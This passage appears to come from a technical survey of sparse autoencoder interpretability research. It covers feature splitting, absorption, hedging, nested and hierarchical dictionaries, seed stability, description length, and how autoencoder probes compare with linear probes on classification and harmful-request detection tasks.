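where $f$ is a latent's strength, $d$ its direction, and $b$ a weighted average of the two dictionaries' offsets. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the sum now counts it twice. These are reconstruction latents, and they have to replace their counterparts instead of joining them.

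Testing every combination would take far too long, so they counted a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. This test predicts the effect on the error fairly well, but they had to lower the cutoff to 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%, roughly half of the 18% gap between the two. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and the largest may have been too, since the error was still falling at the last doubling of dictionary size, from 1.21 to 1.14.

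The remaining latents could replace their counterparts in groups, which almost always lowered the number of active latents. Many were finer versions of a single older latent, as expected from splitting. Others resembled several older latents at once, which splitting does not explain.

### Why the penalty prefers combinations

Leask and colleagues explain these latents with a toy example in which a network represents each input's colour (red, green or blue) and shape (circle, square or triangle). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so that two are active on every input. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active.

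The training loss is lower for the nine-latent dictionary. Suppose the six values have perpendicular directions of length 1, so that a blue square produces the activation $c+s$, where $c$ is the direction for blue and $s$ the direction for square. The six-latent dictionary writes this as $1\cdot c+1\cdot s$, with strengths that add up to 2. Training fixes every direction at length 1, so the "blue square" direction in the nine-latent dictionary is $(c+s)/\sqrt2$, and its latent needs a strength of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. A negative bias can keep "blue circle" and "red square" off. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is $2\lambda$ for the six and $1.41\lambda$ for the nine.

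In fact an autoencoder can do slightly better than a perfect reconstruction by shrinking its strengths a little, which trades some error for a smaller penalty. With the best strengths the losses are

$$\mathcal L_{6}=2-2\left(1-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{9}=2-\left(\sqrt2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

and the second is smaller for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 2, the range in which the six latents fire at all. Designs that fix the number of active latents in advance don't escape. If only one latent may be active, the six-latent dictionary must drop either the colour or the shape.

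This holds whether or not colour and shape go together in the data, and whether or not the network ever combines them. The incentive also grows with the number of attributes. Three attributes with ten values each need 30 separate latents or 1,000 combined ones, and combining them lowers the total strength per input from 3 to 1.73. A larger dictionary can therefore always use its latents for more combinations, which compete for space with concepts it still lacks.

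The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more extreme case, an artificial distribution on which a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents gets a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. Very small dictionaries have the opposite problem, which the survey calls hedging. They can lower the reconstruction error by merging correlated concepts into one latent. Splitting is thus weak evidence about how a network organises its concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so finding base64 split across three latents does not show that the network lacks a general concept of base64.

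### Latents made of latents

If large dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to separate them into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions learned by one of their earlier autoencoders. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them, on average, to reconstruct each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for rugby into meta-latents including sports, references to Ireland, and words that start with R.

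To test whether such lists are meaningful, they gave a language model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing their directions with those of the ordinary latents made the meta-autoencoder only slightly worse. The large dictionary's latents therefore look like combinations of the smaller one's.

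This is good evidence against atomicity, but the Einstein example makes it seem more complete than it is. The meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may well be a sum of broader concepts plus something specific to Einstein. The meta-latents aren't atoms either, because the method that produced them also rewards combinations.

### Different seeds, different latents

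Even at a fixed dictionary size, training does not give a unique set of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the reading directions and once using the writing directions. A pair counted as shared if both matchings produced it and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

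Two runs with different seeds shared 42% of their latents when trained with 32,768 latents on one MLP of Pythia 160M. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one run appeared in none of the other eight. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30%. The overlap rose with longer training but fell as the dictionary grew. If larger dictionaries approached a true list of units, one would expect the overlap to rise with dictionary size.

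Many of the unshared latents had good labels, although they scored lower on average in automated labelling. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and an unrelated meaning. Anyone who trains only one autoencoder will therefore miss some interpretable latents and won't know which ones.

Earlier studies had found much more agreement between dictionaries. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same size, and Braun and colleagues reported that their training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attributed the difference to the earlier studies' smaller dictionaries and older ReLU design, which penalizes activation strength. Their main experiments used TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents,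 and in their tests ReLU autoencoders were more consistent across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

### Latents that recur in every run

One reply is that disagreement between runs is informative, because a researcher can keep the latents that recur. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed that every study report how well its runs agree, measured as the average cosine similarity between matched latents. TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M reached 0.80 after their settings were tuned for agreement. That figure is consistent with Paulo and Belrose, because an average doesn't show how many latents matched well and how many matched badly. If 60% of latents had partners at 0.97 and the rest had partners at 0.55, the average would also be about 0.80. Latents that fired often agreed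 better (0.96 for the most frequent group) than rare ones (0.51).

Song and colleagues also cite a theorem about when dictionaries must match. If every activation is exactly a sum of $k$ directions and the data are varied enough, then any two dictionaries of the same size that reconstruct the activations perfectly with $k$ active latents are identical, apart from order and scale, provided that no two different sums of $k$ latents coincide. But the theorem takes the size and $k$ as given, so it doesn't determine whether to use six latents with two active or nine with one active. In their artificial data, when the dictionary was too large, with 160 latents for 80 true features, each dictionary contained the true features almost perfectly (0.95). Two runs agreed less well with each other (0.77), because several latents fitted each feature about equally well and the runs used different ones.

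Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, scored each latent by how often it reappeared across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and counted, for each latent in one run, how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

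Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for their firing less often. The stability score also detected a failure that automated labelling misses, since autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, but their labels could still score well. Longer training did not eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off near 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

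Together, the unstable latents span roughly the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not random noise. In an artificial test with 20 features in a single plane, the autoencoders recovered the plane but covered it with different directions each time. This resembles the tiling of manifolds, where no set of tiles is the correct one. In GPT-2, however, the shared region takes up about 60% of the dimensions, so the finding narrows down where the unstable latents lie but reveals little about what they represent.

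Stable latents can also seed new dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and after brief further training got a dictionary that reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement across seeds from a simpler change, which forces each latent's reading and writing directions to have a dot product of 1. But recurrence doesn't prove that a latent is a natural unit. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the ReLU design left only 0.3% of latents unstable but explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). The penalty that makes it so stable also rewards combinations such as "blue square", so these can recur in every run too.

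### Stability within a single dictionary

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, use the word stability for something else: whether the units of one dictionary can be told apart. Suppose that no activation uses more than $K$ units, and let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two unit directions, measured by a version of cosine similarity that corrects for directions all activations share. If

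$$\mu<\frac{1}{2K-1}$$

then no activation has two different decompositions. The proof is short. If two combinations of at most $K$ units gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination $h$ of at most $2K$ units that adds up to zero. But the length of such a sum, squared, is at least $(1-(2K-1)\mu)\lVert h\rVert^2$, which is positive.

Real dictionaries break the condition somewhere, so Hu and colleagues ask how nearly they meet it. Let $K_q$ be the number of active units that a share $q$ of inputs do not exceed, and $\mu_q$ the overlap that a share $q$ of pairs do not exceed. Stability is the largest $q$ for which the condition still holds:

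$$q^*=\sup\left\{q\ \middle|\ \mu_q<\frac{1}{2K_q-1}\right\}$$

For a TopK autoencoder with 50 active latents, $K_q$ is always 50, so $q^*$ is the share of pairs that overlap by less than 1/99. On Gemma 2 2B that share was 39%. With 20 active latents, the limit rises to 1/39 and $q^*$ to 85%. Hu and colleagues' design, in which a latent can be positive or negative but must pass a learned threshold to be active, scored above 98% in all eight settings they tested.

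They then compared stability with monosemanticity. For each layer of a model, they sampled ten units from a dictionary and up to ten inputs that activated each unit. A judge then found the largest group of each unit's inputs that one specific concept could explain. For language models, the judge was another language model, and they checked its answers by hand. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder design, the rank correlation between stability and monosemanticity was 0.71. In the eight individual settings, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.

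The correlation makes overlap a plausible warning sign, and measuring overlap takes little compute. But each of the 40 points describes a whole dictionary, so the result doesn't show which latents to trust. The five designs also keep different numbers of latents active, and the stability score depends directly on that number, so some of the correlation may come from sparsity alone. The guarantee also weakens when $q^*$ replaces the strict condition. For example, a dictionary of 221,000 latents has about 24 billion pairs, and at a stability of 99.78% more than 50 million of them may overlap too much.

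If the condition holds, each activation has only one sparse description in a given dictionary's units, but the criterion does not identify a single correct dictionary. In the example of colours and shapes, the six directions do not overlap, and the limit for two active latents is 1/3. The nine directions overlap by at most 1/2, and the limit for one active latent is 1. Both dictionaries therefore get a perfect score. Hu and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder with suitable thresholds can reproduce activations made from such units, but they do not prove that training finds this solution or that another size would lead to the same units. They still set the width themselves, at one point choosing the smallest that pushed both reconstruction and stability above 99%.

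Hu and colleagues also compared their units with HowNet, a database in which experts describe words by basic elements of meaning. Only about 1% of these elements matched a single unit almost completely, and the best-matching combinations contained more than 50 units on average. From this, Hu and colleagues infer that their units are finer than human concepts. But latents for combinations of concepts would produce the same pattern, since each would cover only part of an element.

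### Other units, or a size for the task

Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist, and they tested only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They recommended that researchers who still want canonical units look for them with other methods, since training larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce them. They advised everyone else to treat dictionary size as a practical choice and try several sizes for their task. Nested dictionaries, which hold several sizes at once, later let researchers put off that choice.

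Under the second recommendation, a claim such as "the model has a latent for blue squares" is true only relative to a dictionary of a certain size, and the choice of size needs a reason. Zhang and Wang object that researchers list properties such as atomicity and uniqueness without first saying what the units are for, which would determine the properties that matter. Leask and colleagues' tests suggest that the effect of dictionary size depends on the task. They tried to classify text in eight datasets, for example by the language of a passage or the sentiment of a review, using a single latent each time. The effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied between datasets.

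## 2025 to 2026: dictionaries with several levels of detail

Leask and colleagues advised choosing a dictionary size for each task. Researchers can instead keep broad and narrow units in a single dictionary, with, for example, one unit for punctuation marks and another for commas. Enlarging a sparse autoencoder is not enough, because the new narrow latents tend to damage the broad ones.

### Holes in the broad latents

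Suppose a network represents punctuation with a direction $p$ and adds a perpendicular direction $c$ for commas, both of length 1, so a comma has the activation $p+c$. In the most readable dictionary, a punctuation latent and a comma latent both fire on it. But as with "blue square", the sparsity penalty is lower for one latent with the combined direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, at a strength of 1.41, than for two whose strengths add up to 2. The comma latent therefore learns the combined direction, and the punctuation latent fires on every mark except commas.

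Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It is harder to notice than feature splitting because the broad latent still looks intact. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that seemed to fire on words starting with S but missed "short", which had its own latent. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, to detect an initial S. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant once they removed the probe's direction from that latent. The model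 was still using the general property on this word, although the latent for that property was off.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In an artificial test with four features, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present.

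### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to prevent this. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a set $\mathcal M$ of sizes, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144 must do so, and so on up to the whole dictionary, like Russian dolls inside one another. The loss adds up the errors:

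$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big\lVert x-\Big(b+\sum_{i\le m}f_i d_i\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. A latent in the smallest group contributes to all five reconstructions, while a latent in the outermost group contributes to only one. The smallest group has too few latents for narrow concepts, so its latents learn directions that help on many inputs.

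The comma shows why absorption no longer pays. Let the inner dictionary contain only the punctuation latent and the outer one both latents, and apply a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of strength at each size. Without absorption, the inner dictionary reconstructs $p$ and misses $c$, for a loss of $1+\lambda$, and the outer one adds $2\lambda$. With absorption, the inner dictionary is silent on a comma and misses everything, for a loss of 2, and the outer one adds $1.41\lambda$. Absorption therefore lowers the total only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63. In an ordinary autoencoder, any positive penalty is enough. (These sums leave out the slight shrinking of strengths that lowers the loss a little further.)

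Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial tree of features in which a child can occur only with its parent. In the ordinary autoencoder, parent latents did not fire when a child was present. The nested autoencoder's parent latents still fired in those cases, and it recovered the true feature directions with little overlap.

They then used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents kept the broad latent whole and also had separate latents for Lily and Sue.

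On Gemma 2 2B, they compared nested dictionaries with BatchTopK, an ordinary design that keeps a set number of latents active on average. These are the results for 65,536 latents with an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect one first letter | 3 | 1 |

The nested design's loss in reconstruction is small compared with its gain on absorption, and at higher L0 the two designs harmed the model's predictions about equally. The nested design took about 50% longer to train. In a separate comparison, a second autoencoder trained on the latents' directions, like the one that split "Einstein" into parts, explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK and 42% for the nested design, which suggests that the nested design has fewer combined latents. The nested design also ranks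 first on five of the eight measures in Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* at common sparsity levels.

### What small inner dictionaries get wrong

The innermost group is itself a narrow autoencoder, so it is prone to hedging, the merging of correlated concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains why. Suppose a dictionary has a single latent, and a fifth of punctuation marks are commas. Let $p$ be the direction for punctuation and $c$ the direction for commas. If the latent points exactly along $p$, the squared error averages 0.2 per mark, because the reconstruction leaves out $c$ on every comma. If the latent also includes $c$, with 0.24 times the weight of $p$, the average error falls to about 0.15. Training therefore mixes some of the comma direction into the punctuation latent. In a trained autoencoder with these proportions, the weight of $c$ was about a quarter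 that of $p$, close to the calculated value. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because commas are always punctuation, so adding $c$ doesn't make the latent fire more often.

Absorption makes a parent latent respond less when a child is present, while hedging makes it respond more. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each nested size its own weight in the loss, so that the two errors could cancel. In an artificial case with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary recovered the true features almost exactly, while a much larger weight produced hedging and a weight of zero produced absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each size at about 0.75 times the next larger one beat equal weights on several measures. They also showed that a single weight can't always balance the two errors for every parent.

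Bussmann and colleagues had tried a similar change and rejected it. When they weighted each size by the number of latents it adds, the model's predictions worsened less but absorption increased. A parent latent's exact meaning thus depends on a number the researcher sets.

### Picking latents from what remains

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the way an autoencoder chooses its latents. An ordinary encoder reads every latent from the activation in one step. Theirs follows an older algorithm, matching pursuit, which starts with the whole activation as the unexplained remainder $r$ and repeats two operations:

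$$j=\arg\max_i\ d_i\cdot r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-(d_j\cdot r)\,d_j$$

It picks the latent whose direction best matches the remainder, records the match as that latent's strength, and subtracts the latent's contribution from the remainder. Since each direction has length 1, the new remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used.

For example, let punctuation be $(1,0,0)$, comma $(0,1,0)$ and full stop $(0,0.8,0.6)$, so that the comma and full stop directions overlap. A comma with the activation $(2,1,0)$ gives readings of 2 for punctuation, 1 for comma and a false 0.8 for full stop. Matching pursuit first subtracts punctuation at strength 2, which leaves $(0,1,0)$. It then subtracts the comma at strength 1, which leaves zero, so the full stop's reading drops to 0.

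The method suits a geometry that Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality, in which concepts on different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular but concepts on the same level may overlap. They say that existing autoencoders, including nested ones, fail to capture it. They tested this on an artificial tree of 20 concepts with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary autoencoders absorbed the parents. The nested autoencoder kept the levels apart, but its directions for sibling concepts pointed away from one another more than the true directions did. Hedging could explain this distortion. If a parent latent contains a tenth of each of three perpendicular children, each child latent must subtract the parts that belong to its siblings, which gives the child latents a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with one another. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and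 the siblings unless the siblings overlapped strongly. In four vision models, it also explained more variance than other designs at the same sparsity.

The results are worse for language models. In *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained two such autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. They reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones but seemed to absorb more, and Chanin did not recommend them for practical use. The selection rule helps explain the absorption. If the dictionary contains the combined direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, its reading on a comma is 1.41, against 1 for the punctuation direction. The algorithm therefore picks the combined direction first, which leaves nothing to explain. Subtracting what is already explained cannot undo absorption built into the directions.

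Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, reached a similar conclusion using artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, two thirds of them arranged in trees. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. Packing the features more tightly improved its reconstruction but worsened its recovery, so it was evidently exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. The nested design recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. This test is more demanding than a tree of 20 concepts, and its results are good evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has found a hierarchy.

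### Learning which latent belongs to which

Neither design records which latent is the parent of which. Researchers work out the links afterwards, usually from activation coverage, the share of a child's firings on which the candidate parent also fires:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\#\{x:\ f_p(x)>0\ \text{and}\ f_c(x)>0\}}{\#\{x:\ f_c(x)>0\}}$$

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that high coverage can link unrelated concepts. One latent fired on a fifth of all tokens and had no clear meaning, yet by this measure was the parent of most other latents. Another fired on words such as "today" and "morning", and very weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties counted as its child. Cao and colleagues found such pairs in several designs, including nested autoencoders.

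They therefore added a reconstruction condition. They train a probe to detect when the child fires, take its direction $d^*$ as the child's true concept, and compute

$$S=\min(d^*\cdot d_c,\ d^*\cdot d_p)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions of child and parent. The score is high only if both latents help to build the concept. The time latent scored high with latents for narrower time expressions and low with the political one.

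Their own design, Tree SAE, builds the links into the dictionary. It arranges the latents in layers and assigns each one a parent in an earlier layer, or none. A latent can be active only if its parent is, so coverage is complete by construction. The loss is again a sum of errors, for the first layer alone, then the first two, and so on. For one parent and one child with nearly perpendicular directions, Cao and colleagues derive approximate losses for ordinary and nested training:

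$$L_{\text{ordinary}}\approx1-S_p^2-S_c^2,\qquad L_{\text{nested}}\approx2-2S_p^2-S_c^2$$

$S_p$ and $S_c$ measure how well the parent and the child align with $d^*$. If the child captures the whole concept and the parent captures none of it, the ordinary loss is already zero, so it does not push the parent to align with $d^*$. The nested loss is still 1 in that case, and it falls as the parent aligns.

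A fixed tree would leave many children under parents that rarely fire, so during training the method moves children that have not fired for 10 million tokens to parents with a large accumulated loss per child. For example, if three children need placing and two parents have accumulated losses of 12 and 5, the first parent gets two children and the second gets one.

The main test used GPT-2 small and dictionaries of about 24,000 latents. For each design, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 frequent latents, found their likely children, and counted a pair as valid if both directions were among the five that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAE had substantially more valid pairs than the nested, matching-pursuit and ordinary designs, but its links were only slightly better than those that a coverage-based search found in the same dictionary. Tree SAE did about as well as the nested design on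 absorption, while matching pursuit did worse than an ordinary autoencoder.

The tree guarantees coverage, so only the direction match is informative in this test, and some of Tree SAE's pairs failed it. Tree SAE also has more latents that never activate than other designs do, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure.

### Description length as a way to choose

A hierarchical dictionary still has a size and a number of levels, and researchers have mostly set both by trial. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to choose them by description length, the number of bits needed to state a description. They picture a sender who transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and a receiver who uses the dictionary to rebuild the activation. If $B$ is the number of bits for each strength and $D$ the number of latents, an activation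 costs at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits. A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but naming each one takes longer. Suppose three dictionaries reconstruct equally well and $B$ is 7:

| Latents | Active | Bits per active latent | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 680 |
| 65,536 | 25 | 7 + 16 = 23 | 575 |
| 1,048,576 | 24 | 7 + 20 = 27 | 648 |

The widest dictionary gives the sparsest codes, but the middle one gives the shortest description length. Sending the dictionary also takes bits, but it is sent only once, so this matters little for a large dataset.

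For a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and 65 active, Ayonrinde and colleagues get 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 raw numbers. They report that a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text needs 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. Multiplying the two terms in the formula's bracket instead of adding them produces the published figure. The extreme dictionary still needs more bits than the ordinary one, but the gap is much smaller. The comparison also favours the ordinary dictionary, which captures only 93% of the variance.

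Their one full test of the method used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the narrow ones learned small fragments of digits and the widest learned something close to whole digits. The one with the shortest description learned pen strokes that occur in several digits.

Minimizing description length also means adding a latent for a combination of features only when the combination is common. Suppose two yes-or-no features each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, two separate latents take 0.938 bits per input, and adding a third for the combination raises this to 0.954. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, adding the third latent lowers the total from 0.938 to 0.685 bits. By contrast, the combined latent lowers L0 in both cases.

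Parent latents always do at least as well as absorbed ones under this rule. If a tenth of tokens are punctuation marks and a fifth of those are commas, an absorbed dictionary has one latent for commas and one for all other marks. With $H$ as the entropy of a yes-or-no event, it costs

$$H(0.02)+H(0.08)\approx0.544\ \text{bits}$$

per token. Sending "punctuation" first, and "comma" only if there is a mark, costs

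$$H(0.1)+0.1\,H(0.2)\approx0.541\ \text{bits}$$

The hierarchy has the shorter description length, but by less than half a percent. For concepts as rare as most of those in a language model, the difference is too small to settle the choice in practice.

The researcher must also first set the largest error to tolerate, and a looser tolerance can lead to a different dictionary. Two researchers who agree on the tolerance and the candidates will choose the same dictionary, which is an advantage over choosing by eye. But the result is the best code for the data at that accuracy, and the network may organise its computation differently.

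### The network's hierarchy or the training loss's?

A nested loss produces broad latents whether or not the network has broad concepts, because the loss trains a small group of latents to reconstruct as much of every activation as possible. The researcher also chooses the number of groups. When Bussmann and colleagues used three groups instead of five, absorption rose. With ten groups, absorption fell slightly, but the automated labelling scores and the model's predictions got much worse.

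The methods also partly impose the shape of the hierarchy. To draw trees for the TinyStories model, Bussmann and colleagues linked similar latents across dictionaries of different sizes. Many narrow latents had several plausible parents, but the researchers kept only the closest. Tree SAE allows each latent only one parent by design. In either case, a latent for commas would get a single parent, even though a comma can end a clause or separate the digits of a number.

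The artificial tests use data that contain a hierarchy by design, so they show that a method can find an existing hierarchy, but not that it would avoid producing one when the data have none. They still need a control using data without any hierarchy or a network with random weights. Any equally convincing trees the method found there would have to come from the training loss. The closest existing evidence comes from models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers know which features of the board to look for. Nested autoencoders did no better there than other designs, and slightly worse when many latents were active.

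Some evidence that language models have hierarchies comes from work that did not rely on a nested loss. Kiho Park and colleagues found in 2024 that a model represents a category such as "dog" in two ways. One direction marks whether the text concerns a dog, and a separate small subspace holds the breeds as points of a polytope, a many-cornered solid. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) copies this arrangement, with a small general autoencoder on top and specialised ones below. The 2024 finding makes hierarchy in general plausible, but it does not confirm any particular link that an autoencoder learns. A shape in the activations may also reflect the statistics of language without the network using it, as with the circle of months in GPT-2.

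A stronger test would intervene on the network, as the absorption study did with "short", by removing a learned parent's direction from the activations for each of its children in turn. If the network itself uses the parent feature, it should lose what the children share but still distinguish them. For example, without the punctuation direction, the model should handle commas and full stops worse in the same ways but still tell them apart. If the parent is only an average of its children that lowers the training loss, the damage should be slight or differ from child to child. The comparisons between nested, matching-pursuit and tree autoencoders rely mainly on reconstruction, probes and which latents fire together, and none of these measures can distinguish the two cases.

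## 2025 to 2026: judging a decomposition by the tasks it serves

A dictionary's broad latents may come from the training loss, so it is unclear whether they are the network's own units. One response is to judge a decomposition by its usefulness instead, and to call it adequate for a given task if it helps with that task more than simpler methods do. In 2025 several groups applied this standard to sparse autoencoders, and a simpler method did better on most of the tasks they tried.

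Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* why such tests are needed. Reconstruction error is easy to measure and improve, but lowering it may not help us understand the network better. If the latents capture a model's true concepts, they should give an advantage on some practical task that is hard to fake.

### Classifying text from a few latents

Kantamneni and colleagues chose the task of training probes, like the one that detected an initial S in the study of absorption. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The ordinary probes read Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text, and the autoencoder probes used a public autoencoder's latents at the same position. To choose the latents, they averaged each one's strength separately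 over the training texts with the answer yes and those with the answer no. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest gaps between the two averages and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to them.

With plenty of clean data, such a probe should do worse than a probe on the raw activation, because the latents are a lossy summary of it. It might do better when the data are poor. A probe on the raw activation has thousands of weights to fit and can pick up chance patterns in the training set, while a probe on 16 meaningful latents is less prone to this. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested four difficult conditions. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels at random. For eight datasets, they made the test text differ from the training text, for example by translating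 it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

The baselines were five classifiers on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The comparison measures how much a practitioner gains by adding autoencoder probes to these baselines. The practitioner picks the method that scores best on validation data, records its score on separate test data, and repeats the process with the autoencoder probes included. The score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on test, and an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner then picks the autoencoder probe and loses 0.02 in test AUC. Choosing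 by test score would have hidden this loss.

Under normal conditions, an autoencoder probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, one scored best for up to 40 datasets, but the average test score did not improve at any setting. Validation data are misleading when labels are wrong or the text has changed, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both conditions.

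The failure on changed text was the most surprising, since a latent that represents a concept should still detect it when the wording changes. One latent identified sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in other languages, the latent was most active on the English and did not fire on the French at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the text on which people had based it.

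An earlier study by Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the difference to pooling. The Anthropic researchers had taken each latent's highest strength over all the tokens of a text, whereas the new study read only the last token. Pooling raised the share of datasets on which the autoencoder probe won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the opposing probes still saw only the last token. Taking the highest value of each entry of the raw activation is a poor remedy, because a single entry has no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns where in the text to look:

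$$\text{score}=\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t\cdot q)\,(x_t\cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ sets how much each token counts, and $v$ detects the concept. When this probe was added to the baselines, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Their earlier gain from pooling had come mostly from using more of the text than the baselines did. These shares are based on few cases, since the study describes a sample of 60 datasets and the percentages are consistent with 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

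### Detecting harmful requests

In a parallel project at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) focused on a single task that matters for safety. They tested whether a probe could detect harmful requests, even when these came with a jailbreak, a text designed to get past the model's refusals. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks not in the training set. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a dangerous request that the model is told only to rewrite in capitals.

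Smith and colleagues expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better than a linear probe on the whole activation, for the reason Kantamneni and colleagues gave. Instead, the linear probe did better and was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. The best single latent did worse. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but still lost accuracy on new ones. The researchers suspected that their public autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained them further on the model's own conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

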